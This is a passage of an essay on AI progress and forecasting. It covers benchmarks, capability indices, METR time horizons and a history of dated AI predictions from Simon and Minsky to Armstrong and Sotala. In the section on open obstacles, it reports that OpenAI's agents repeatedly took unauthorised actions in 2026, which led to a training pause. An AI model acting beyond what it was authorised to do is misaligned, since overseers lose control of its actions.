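Waymo, Google's sister company, opened rides without a human driver to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, although the wide rollout that carmakers had predicted for that year did not happen. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Waymo analysed 127 million of its driverless miles and found about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than it would expect from human drivers in the same places. In 2023 a car run by its rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year.

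Rare situations still cause trouble, though much less than in 2018. When a power cut in December 2025 switched off traffic lights across San Francisco, Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. Waymo also operates only in areas it has prepared, whereas a person with a licence can drive almost anywhere.

### False statements and multi-step reasoning

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could write fluently on almost any subject, but much of what it wrote was false. Lin and colleagues (2021) built a test, TruthfulQA, from 817 questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. The best model answered 58 per cent of them truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. For a while, making models larger generally made their answers less truthful, because larger models had learned the misconceptions better.

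Part of the cause is how developers score their models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If a wrong answer instead lost t/(1 − t) points, a model whose answer has a chance p of being right could expect p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer would lose three points, and answering would raise the expected score only if the chance of being right was above 75 per cent.

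OpenAI compared two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly. A version of GPT-5 answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by correct answers puts the older model first, even though it made nearly three times as many errors. Some evaluators have changed their scoring. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes a test, AA-Omniscience, that deducts points for wrong answers. False statements have become less common, but no developer has eliminated them.

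Developers solved multi-step reasoning faster, at least for problems with checkable answers. Such reasoning is difficult because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a 50-step argument without error 8 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 61 per cent of the time. In 2021 the largest language models still failed most primary-school word problems. A year later, Google researchers raised one model's score on such problems from 18 to 57 per cent by showing it a few worked solutions, which led it to write out its own steps.

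In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 averaged 74 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. The following summer, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

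Later claims go much further. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in his newsletter, *AI #196*, that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He says the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that Anthropic has cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mowshowitz is a commentator, so this is second-hand evidence for an extraordinary result, and the case for calling the 2021 obstacle closed does not depend on it.

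### The supply of training text

Language models had improved mainly because developers trained bigger ones on more text, but the text was going to run out. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Two years later they put the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If training sets tripled every year from that size, they would pass 300 trillion within three years.

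In November 2024 Sutskever, by then a co-founder of a rival company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Many commentators took his remark as a sign that AI progress was about to stall.

OpenAI has since published perplexity figures that partly support Sutskever. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, as a geometric average, has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the figures changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, then improved markedly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that this pattern is an artefact of measurement.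 OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on, and a change in how its models divide text into tokens may also have distorted the comparison.

If the figures are right, one route to better models was blocked for nearly three years, while models kept getting much better through another, reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. This needs problems with checkable answers, but not more human writing. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed example in January 2025, in which reinforcement learning alone raised a model's score on a mathematics exam from 16 to 71 per cent.

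The worry about scaling was therefore reasonable as a claim about pre-training but wrong as a forecast for AI as a whole. Developers may still run short of human text. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and saw no major limit in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR added that it had changed its mind several times about possible bottlenecks and had little confidence in this conclusion.

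### Which obstacles are closed

The newest obstacle is unauthorised behaviour by agents, language models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools. In 2026 agents at OpenAI repeatedly took actions nobody had authorised. The company paused training of its most capable models in September and, according to Reuters, shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November, but the new release does not show that the problem is solved.

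The table gives the year each obstacle was clearly documented and the year of the first large improvement, if any. "Closed" means the obstacle no longer hinders the kind of work that exposed it.

| Obstacle | On record | First large improvement | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 2013 | – | Open |
| Shortcuts in image recognition | 2018 | 2021 | Reduced |
| Rare driving situations | 2018 | 2020 | Reduced |
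| False statements | 2021 | 2025 | Reduced |
| Multi-step reasoning with checkable answers | 2021 | 2024 | Closed |
| Slower gains from pre-training | 2024 | 2026 | Closed for now |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | 2026 | – | Open |

The two closed cases lasted two and a half years on average, but this figure is likely to underestimate how long modern obstacles last, because obstacles that end quickly are counted first and those still unresolved are left out. Estimating human lifespans in 2026 from only the people born since 2013 who had already died would produce the same bias.

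A standard correction adds up all the years spent waiting, including unfinished waits, and divides the total by the number of waits that ended. This assumes that an obstacle has the same chance of ending in any year. The seven obstacles total 39 years of waiting, and two have ended, which gives an average of about 20 years. If the first large improvement counts as an ending, the total is 27 years with five endings, an average of about five years.

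The estimates of two and a half, five and 20 years come from the same seven cases. Like the early case histories, these cases are too few for a reliable forecast and omit obstacles that researchers overcame quickly. The estimate depends heavily on how one treats partial success, because an obstacle can be reduced enough for a profitable taxi service long before anyone can say that it is solved.

### How long benchmarks last

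Benchmarks provide many more cases, with exact dates. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, appeared in late 2023. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, says on an Epoch AI podcast that GPQA became saturated in the winter of 2025, and he considers two years an impressively long time for a benchmark to last. Some newer benchmarks have become saturated sooner.

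| Benchmark | Released | Best score at or near release | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Single digits | 84.6% (February 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% (September 2026) |

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The software around a model, called a harness, affects the result because it controls what the model sees and remembers. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on its standard harness, which is the one to use when comparing models.

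FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI corrected the set in June 2026 after finding errors in a large share of FrontierMath's problems. This reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the first and last scores come from different sets. Removing problems cannot explain much of the rise, since 5 per cent of 50 problems is two or three, and three out of 43 is only 7 per cent. Corrected answers may have raised scores a little more. Epoch AI has declared the benchmark saturated.

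These benchmarks are famous partly because AI systems quickly reached high scores on them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) took a broader sample in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They collected benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers and from widely cited papers, kept those with clear scoring and reasonably current results, and added some to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. This gave them 60 text benchmarks. A team of 23 researchers recorded each one's age, size, format and other properties.

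They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems attainable. To measure this, they take the best score, s₁, the fifth-best, s₅, and the number of questions, n, and calculate the uncertainty in the gap:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Akhtar and colleagues then divide the gap s₁ − s₅ by SE to get R, and define the saturation index as exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the uncertainty. For example, on a 400-question test where s₁ is 90 per cent and s₅ is 87 per cent, SE is about 0.10, R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. They count 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

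By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. The highly saturated share was 43 per cent among benchmarks less than two years old and 55 per cent among those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions secret made no detectable difference, but only four benchmarks kept theirs secret. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate.

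The count of 29 is sensitive to how the index is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n in the formula, rather than by n as in ordinary sampling theory, so that very large tests do not dominate. Dividing by n would cut the index in the 400-question example from 0.92 to 0.17, which counts as low saturation. When they tried this on their own data, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, but the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a hard test can look saturated if five models all do equally badly on it.

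Benchmark scores that have stopped rising can rise again, which matters for the obstacle argument. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) sorted 1,079 curves of record scores in language and image tasks by shape: 460 grew fairly steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed nearly flat before a sudden jump. The first ARC-AGI test, from 2019, later followed the third pattern. GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent on it in 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached 76 per cent that December, and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent in July 2026. Akhtar and colleagues had given ARC-AGI as an example of a benchmark that resists saturation.

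Ott and colleagues' sample also leaves out many failures. They included a curve only if it had at least five results over at least a year, and about half of the 3,765 benchmarks in their data had fewer than three results at different dates. If researchers try a benchmark once, make no progress and move on, that benchmark never produces a curve.

### Overall measures of capability

Because individual benchmarks saturate so quickly, Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model gives each AI system an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and predicts a score of 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))). A system whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because different benchmarks have been run on some of the same systems, the model can put an old system and a new one on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same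 benchmark.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index in March 2023, o1 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra the score rose at about 16 points a year, so the faster pace has continued on publicly released models without clearly increasing again.

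METR's work at Anthropic gives a higher figure for the most recent period. Infobae reports that capabilities have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index of benchmark results that Anthropic uses. METR attributes most of the speed-up to help from AI. The calculation includes unreleased models, which may explain much of the difference from Epoch AI's trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the results for public models alone could also fit a single jump in the spring of 2026 with no other change in pace.

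Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the published report "is missing too much". METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

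METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, uses more familiar units. The 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing, where length is the time skilled people need. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates success to length. In a simple version, the chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + t/h), where h is the horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks.

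| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The original paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) revised its tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or a factor of 17 a year. Most later estimates are close to four months, or a factor of eight a year. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about a factor of ten a year and suggests that reinforcement learning caused a spurt that will fade once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute.

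A correction in March 2026 cut METR's horizons for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and the first four values in the table predate it. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks, because too few of the tasks are long enough to test such models. The value in the last row is therefore a minimum, and the trend after early 2026 is hard to judge.

An independent reanalysis supports METR's estimate of the growth rate in time horizons more than its estimates of the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test whether METR's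 human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks. If they were, the doubling time could be wrong too.

In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on work that called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

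Scores on a different index, from Artificial Analysis, kept rising in the autumn. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 59 in late October (PYMNTS, *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 65 in November (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Artificial Analysis regularly replaces the tests in its index and has retired GPQA Diamond, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the index.

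None of these scales has units of equal size, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. A rise from 20 to 21 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 30 to 31, but nobody knows whether a model that goes from 140 to 145 on a capabilities index has improved as much as one that goes from 160 to 165. A claim that progress is "90 per cent faster" therefore depends on the scale. The case for an acceleration since 2024 is still fairly good, because two measures built in different ways both show it.

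### Whether solving a benchmark solves the obstacle

Short benchmark lifetimes partly reflect how people choose the tasks. A benchmark is most useful if current systems fail it but can soon start to make progress. Under Epoch AI's formula with a slope of 0.4, a score climbs from 5 to 95 per cent as ability rises by about 15 points, which takes a year at the recent pace. On a test 60 points beyond the best current system, every model would score close to zero for more than three years, and the test's creator would have nothing to report. Few people build such tests, so the average lifetime of published benchmarks is weak evidence about problems that are still far out of reach.

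The essay *interpreting the metr time horizons post* argues that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the systems of 2035 because suitable benchmarks do not exist yet. Even experienced benchmark designers can misjudge how hard their tasks will be for models. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI designed MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild a program without seeing its source code, to be very hard, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before he released it.

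Most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can grade, and reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks. Progress on them may therefore be faster than progress on the other work people want AI to do.

For this reason, critics say, solving a benchmark does not necessarily overcome the underlying obstacle. Adamczewski himself says that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that could answer questions like GPQA's to affect the economy much more than models had when they were getting half of them right. On the same podcast, Burnham contrasts two tests of paid work. OpenAI's GDPval supplies all the documents for a self-contained task, and models were close to saturating it early in 2026. Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, many of them visual, and models were failing it badly. One model, asked to draw the Superman logo, produced an unrecognisable blob.

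Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. It finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures support the first finding. Its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Yet METR's chart had put the 50 per cent horizon at about 12 hours in February that year.

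The same figures give less support to Naam's claim about growth. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they completed 35 per cent of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. The length of task they could handle at that level of success had therefore more than doubled in about seven months. At 80 per cent success, Naam finds much slower growth between June and October. Both findings can be true, because an agent can become capable of long tasks well before it becomes reliable at them.

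Burnham answers the critics by claiming only what a benchmark tests. A model that does well on GPQA can answer self-contained science questions of that kind, and nobody should have expected it to do a scientist's job. His example is Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. They are named after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, and they require the same kind of everyday knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought machines would need to translate "pen". When language models mastered them, one of the main barriers to talking with a computer had mostly gone, though daily life did not change overnight.

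## Dated predictions by individuals

Benchmarks show when an advance happened, but evaluating the obstacle argument also requires predictions with deadlines, which show whether the advance came later than people expected. Researchers have made such predictions since the 1950s.

### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, his partner in building some of the first AI programs. In the printed version, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that within ten years:

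1. a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
2. a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about the characteristics of programs.

The chess prediction is the easiest to check. Dreyfus reported that in October 1960 Newell and Simon's program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. In 1967, the deadline year, the best program had only just beaten a person in a tournament game for the first time. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, 39 and a half years after the talk, or about four times the predicted wait. Kasparov's title was not at stake, so this match fulfills the prediction only if "champion" means "best player".

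Progress on proving theorems by machine looked better than it was. A program that Herbert Gelernter wrote at IBM proved that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. The two triangles have the same pair of sides with the same angle between them, so they match and the base angles are equal. W. R. Ashby, a leading cyberneticist, wrote that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that it went back to Pappus, around AD 300. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years' time, and that forecast failed too.

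When the prediction came true depends on what "discover" and "important" mean. In 1976 a computer checked nearly 2,000 cases in the proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, but people had designed the proof. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, and found the whole argument by itself. Anyone who considers that result too minor would have to pick a later date. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Mowshowitz reports would certainly be important enough, though a mathematician shares the credit.

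The music prediction never had a clear standard. Simon could already point to a University of Illinois computer that composed in the manner of Palestrina, and to a judge who called the result "aesthetically interesting", according to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). A better candidate came in 1997, when an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces in the style of Bach. The audience thought that the piece by David Cope's program was real Bach and that the piece by a human professor was the computer's. But listeners at a concert are not critics, and a good imitation might not count as having considerable value of its own.

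The prediction about psychology has not come true. Gigerenzer and Goldstein explain in a chapter on Simon's work that he regarded a program that simulates thought as itself a psychological theory, much like a set of equations in physics. Many psychologists who study memory and reasoning began to describe the mind as an information processor, but most theories of personality, emotion or social behaviour have never been programs or statements about programs.

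| Prediction for 1967 | Earliest reasonable date | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | 1997 | 40 |
| Important theorem | 1996 | 39 |
| Valued music | 1997 | 40 |
| Psychology as programs | Not yet | – |

The three waits agree so closely partly by luck, because someone with stricter standards for theorems or music would choose later dates.

Simon and Newell warned their audience that successful programs were still very few. A year later, they and J. C. Shaw wrote that only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would be needed. This is a clear example of the first-step fallacy, since their chess program was still full of bugs.

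In the 1998 email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon told the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport that the four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again. The blog post Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) counts only the chess prediction as having come true. Simon's verdict makes sense if the predictions are judged by the direction of progress, but their ten-year timeline would have badly misled anyone who planned around it.

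### Other early forecasts

Simon also claimed that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote this from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, dates it to 1960. The prediction had not come true by 1980 or by 1985.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better. If a machine types ten times as fast as a person and digs twice as fast, having the machine type and the person dig can get more done. Simon's claim about what machines could technically do was therefore as sweeping as it sounds.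 His prediction about which jobs would stay human has been much more accurate.

The most extreme early prediction may have been made up. In 1970 Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Muehlhauser found several reasons to doubt the quotation. Minsky denied it when he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal and later said it was made up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, complained that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

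Even without that quotation, Minsky looks too optimistic. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline passed in the 1990s.

The British mathematician I. J. Good changed his predicted date over time. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which puts it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978 as the year machines would start an explosion in science. By 1970 he expected a machine that far surpassed people to arrive in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Between the 1962 and 1970 forecasts, the predicted wait grew from 16 years to 24.

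Turing came much closer. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. In a 2024 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who talked to GPT-4 for five minutes judged it to be human 54 per cent of the time. Turing's prediction required only 30 per cent, so it came true at most 74 years after he made it.

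### Early sceptics

Many well-informed people were never persuaded. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that an existing IBM computcould eventually read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who later chaired ALPAC, replied that these were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested at the same panel that translation and pattern recognition might need a machine in which no single component had an easily described job, which is a fair description of a neural network. Two years later, though, he expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two unless knowledge of the brain advanced sharply.

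Muehlhauser guessed that if he had read for fewer than 15 hours at the time and talked with a few optimists, he might well have believed Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours, he thought he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he made this guess with hindsight, but a careful reader could at least have found the doubts on record.

Dreyfus correctly expected that the chess prediction would fail and that translation programs would struggle with ambiguity, but he underestimated what digital computers could do. An MIT chess program beat him in 1967, and language models on digital hardware now handle much of the ambiguity that he thought would require a different kind of machine.

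Muehlhauser judges Dreyfus's 1965 critique more generously, calling it largely correct for roughly the right reasons. He thinks Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed with the methods of the time. This reading makes many individual passages defensible, but it fits badly with Dreyfus's call for a different kind of computer. Seymour Papert identified the underlying mistake in a long rebuttal, now online at Daily Papert as *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He complained that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist.

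### Recent deadlines

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, breast screening with AI support found at least as many cancers as the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. But radiologists also do procedures, advise other doctors and deal with unusual cases, and American hospitals were still short of them in 2025. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

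In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. It had none that year. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service, a small one in Austin, in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. That October he claimed that the 90 per cent figure already held at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. In early 2026 Google's finance chief put her company's share at about half. Amodei had not specified whose code he meant, so people can defend or reject the prediction depending on which firms they count. The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure its share of the work, since an engineer may spend a day deciding what to build and then have AI write all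 the code.

Predictions that machines would *not* do something have also failed. In a 1958 letter that Acquisition Talk quotes, Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, mocked Simon and Newell with a "Principle of Optimism" for would-be prophets: "Never make negative predictions." A single machine can disprove such a prediction, but nothing can disprove a prediction that machines will do something some day.

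Several later sceptics would have benefited from Bellman's advice:

- In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess.
- In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that it might be a hundred years, or even longer, before a computer beat people at the board game Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 19 years later.
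- In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules that drivers follow when they turn left across oncoming traffic. By 2010 Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads. Levy and Murnane may have been right about the rules, since modern systems learn much of this behaviour from data.
- In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could answer such questions the next year.

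LeCun could reasonably reply that a correct answer about a table does not prove that a model understands physics, but that would make the prediction much harder to test.

### A collection of 95 predictions

People remember these forecasts because they were bold or badly wrong, so they cannot show how experts usually err. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to study a large set of predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature from 1950 onward and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

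Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to one year. For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "2030 to 2045" became 2037. If a predictor named a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year. He also included predictions of AI below or above human level without adjusting their dates. Some choices were judgement calls, since "within thirty years" could mean either a range ending in thirty years or a date thirty years away.

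The dates disagreed wildly. Gaps of fifty years between experts were common, and seven predictions fell after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories about how people choose a date:

- **People predict AI just in time to save their own lives.** This is the Maes-Garreau law. For 55 predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of the dates fell within five years of the expected death, so they rejected the theory.
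- **AI is always about 20 years away.** They found some support for this. Of 62 predictions that they classed as expert, 21 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, or 34 per cent. Of 33 that they classed as non-expert, 13 did, or 39 per cent.

Because the two groups looked alike, Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing. They also found a similar pattern in 15 predictions whose dates had passed, and inferred that newer predictions probably shared the old errors. This inference is weak. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction with an earlier date had failed and every prediction with a later date was still open. Whether a prediction had failed therefore depended only on its date, not on how well the person had reasoned.

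They had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts do best when they get quick feedback, and nobody who predicts human-level AI gets any for decades. They also distinguished "grind", hard work whose length people can estimate fairly well, from "insight", which depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example of insight was the Riemann Hypothesis, which they thought was probably not close to being solved because it had been open for so long. If the proof that Mowshowitz reports is sound, the solution came 14 years later. The distinction matters for the growth argument because a bigger workforce speeds up grind fairly predictably, but it is much harder to predict how much sooner more researchers will produce a missing idea.

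### The misread column

The finding about experts rested on a mistake, which Katja Grace explained in 2016 on the blog of AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive. The public dataset had no column for whether someone was an expert, but it had one for how the person had arrived at the prediction, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". In that column, 62 entries were "expert authority" and 33 were not, the same numbers that Armstrong and Sotala had given for experts and non-experts. Sotala agreed that they must have mistaken the "expert authority" entries for a count of experts.

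"Expert authority" seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who built a careful model therefore counted as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of general AI, was grouped with the non-experts, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, with the experts. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Good and Hans Moravec appeared in both groups because each had made at least two predictions and argued for them in different ways.

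Even with correct labels, the comparison would have been inconclusive because the groups had only 62 and 33 predictions. Chance alone can easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points between groups that small, so a real difference of that size could have gone unnoticed.

Grace's post includes new figures from Armstrong, who sorted an edited version of the data by the predictor's field. Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers work directly on building a generally capable machine, while AI researchers work on more ordinary problems in AI.

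| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The data contradict the claim that experts and laypeople make similar predictions. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years ahead, and four times as likely as people classed as "others". Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages are unreliable.

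The finding that predictors disagree widely still holds, since it never depended on the labels, and so does the evidence against the Maes-Garreau law. The evidence for a cluster around 20 years is weaker. Armstrong still saw the cluster in every group except "others", but it is much clearer among AGI researchers and futurists than among AI researchers in general. These results show only that experts differ from other people, not that they are accurate. The difference could come from knowledge or from the kind of person who chooses to work on AGI.

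### Five case studies

Armstrong and Sotala next worked with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh to look closely at a few famous predictions. In their 2014 paper, which Armstrong presented online in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI*, they assess how believable each prediction should have seemed when it was made.

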